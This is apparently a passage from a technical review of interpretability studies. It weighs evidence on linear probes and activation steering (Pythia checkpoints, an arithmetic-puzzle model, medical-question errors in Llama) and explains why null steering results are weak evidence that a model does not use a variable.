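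In two of the eight cases, compliance with the system prompt stayed near zero even with the successful direction. In one of them, the system prompt asked for JSON and the user asked for plain text. When the instructions were swapped, steering produced the plain text requested by the system prompt 85% of the time. Steering that only favoured plain text would have the same effect, so this pair is weak evidence that steering changed which instruction the model followed. The conflict over tense has the same problem. The conflicts over list style and opening greeting are more convincing, because steering raised compliance above 65% with the instructions in either order.

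All five explanations are still possible for the two cases that stayed near zero. Steering may have moved the model towards JSON, but not enough to change its response. This could be tested by measuring whether steering raises the logit of an opening brace, the first character of a JSON answer, relative to that of an ordinary first word. If this difference doesn't change, patching in the state from a run in which the model obeys a request for JSON could find the layers and tokens that matter.

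### Reading and steering during training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asks when in training a variable becomes readable and when steering along its direction begins to work. The experiment used Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved during training, called checkpoints. It covered six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and four families of tasks. Xun measured three things at each checkpoint:

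- **Internal readability** is the AUROC of a logistic probe on the hidden state.
- **Behavioural readability** is the AUROC of the model's own answer score, which is the logit of the designated answer minus the highest other logit.
- **Causal efficacy** is the change in the answer score after adding the probe's unit-length direction. Xun subtracts the average change from random directions and divides by their standard deviation.

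The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 onwards. The answers took much longer to improve. In the 12-billion-parameter model, behavioural readability was 0.524 at step 1,000 and reached 0.909 only at the last checkpoint. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, meaning its result stayed within two standard deviations of the random average. Four of the other five effects were harmful, all within the first 2,000 steps. The one helpful effect appeared in the largest model at step 8,000 and was gone by step 16,000.

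Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The data support the claim that they become readable better than the claim that they later become causal. Five of the 48 tests gave results outside the two-standard-deviation range, somewhat more than the two or so expected by chance. But the results show no lasting change from ineffective to effective steering, so they can't be used to measure a delay between reading and control.

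The readability result also needs a control. A probe that is almost perfect when the model's own answers are near chance may be picking up a simple feature of the prompt that is preserved in the hidden state. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model would show how much the model's training contributes to the probe's accuracy.

The strength of the push is another problem. In the largest model, the typical size of the natural component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. A push of length 1 was therefore about 26 times the natural component at the first checkpoint and less than half of it at the last. The early pushes may have been so large that they harmed the answers, and the later ones may have been too weak. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at every strength tried, but the paper doesn't list the strengths.

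Xun explains the null results by saying that the model represents the variable more and more strongly along the direction, while the output depends on it less and less. Xun's evidence is that the steering effect divided by the size of the natural component stayed below 0.11%. But this ratio divides a change in logits by a length in the hidden state, so it can't be read as a percentage, and it falls as the natural component grows even if the steering effect stays the same. No steering effect was larger than 0.016, which is below the experiment's noise level for the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033).

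The least likely explanation for the steering failure at the end of training is that the model did not use the variable. By then, the largest model's answer score distinguished the right labels with an AUROC of 0.909, so the model must have used the variable or something closely related to it. Xun took the steering direction from a logistic probe, which often steers badly, and applied it only at the site chosen for probing. Either choice could explain the failure. The answer score uses logits, so a lack of room for it to change is less of a concern than in the yes-or-no experiment. Xun did not test for non-linear effects.

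Xun fixed the analysis in advance. The results were indeterminate for both main hypotheses, which concerned how the onset of control changes with model size and with training time. A replication on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, counted as weak under the preset rules. This openness makes the results easier to judge, but the evidence for a general order of development is weak.

A stronger experiment would patch whole hidden states between prompts with opposite labels, at every layer and checkpoint. If the probe could read the variable at step 1,000 but patching changed the answers only from, say, step 32,000, that would show the delay. Steering along the mean difference, by an amount equal to the natural gap between the classes, would then show whether one direction is enough to change the answers.

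### When many steering attempts fail

Searching over many directions and layers can rule out an unlucky choice of either as the reason steering fails. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, made such a search practical by training a model with only 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine six numbers to reach a target and could backtrack from dead ends. Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution.

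Nwadike and colleagues steered with probe directions, mean differences and vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely. They varied the layers, tokens, components and steering strengths, but no setting consistently helped. In the best attention-head results, steering corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 or 4 correct ones wrong. Steering did change the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked, so it was strong enough to affect the model's behaviour.

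They suggest that correctness may have a non-linear geometry. But a linear probe already reads it well, so any non-linearity would have to lie mainly in how later layers respond. A simpler possibility is that the signal can indicate that a solution has gone wrong without containing the right one. Raising the score for "plain text" specifies a kind of response, but a higher score for "on the right track" leaves open which two numbers to combine next. The model might use the signal to determine when to backtrack, and that effect would be hard to see in the final answer.

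Steering can fail even when there is evidence that the model uses the information. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 points better than always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 steering settings improved the answers to 1,273 questions, although steering refusals worked in a separate test.

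Liu then erased the direction with LEACE. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. Steering alone would have made the direction look unused. Liu argues that the direction overlaps heavily with others the model needs for the task, so steering can't correct the error without disturbing other computation. The erasure shows that something along the direction matters, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the error signal itself, since LEACE also removes whatever correlates with it.

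Sadeghi and Becker's push towards "unknown" had little effect on factual questions where the models' wrong answers were consistent, possibly because there was little room for change. The same push worked much better on questions where the wrong answers varied. An experimenter who tested only the first kind of question might have concluded that the models don't use the direction.

The reverse also occurs, when information steers behaviour but is hard to read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its hidden state. In one Llama model, adding such a vector made the model give the first letter of a word with 96.0% accuracy. Applying the model's output matrix directly to the middle-layer states recovered the answer only 4.7% of the time. A trained probe might have done better, but the result shows that a direction can control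 an answer without resembling the answer's own output direction. Searching only among directions that can be used to read the answer can therefore miss directions that steer the model.

A null steering result is weaker evidence that a model does not use a variable if the experiment often misses real effects. Suppose models use half of the variables that probes can read, and steering never appears to work on an unused one. If the experiment misses 30% of the used variables, a null result lowers the probability that a variable is used from 50% to 0.15/0.65, or 23%. If it misses 70%, as a test of one direction at one layer might, the probability falls only to 0.35/0.85, or 41%.
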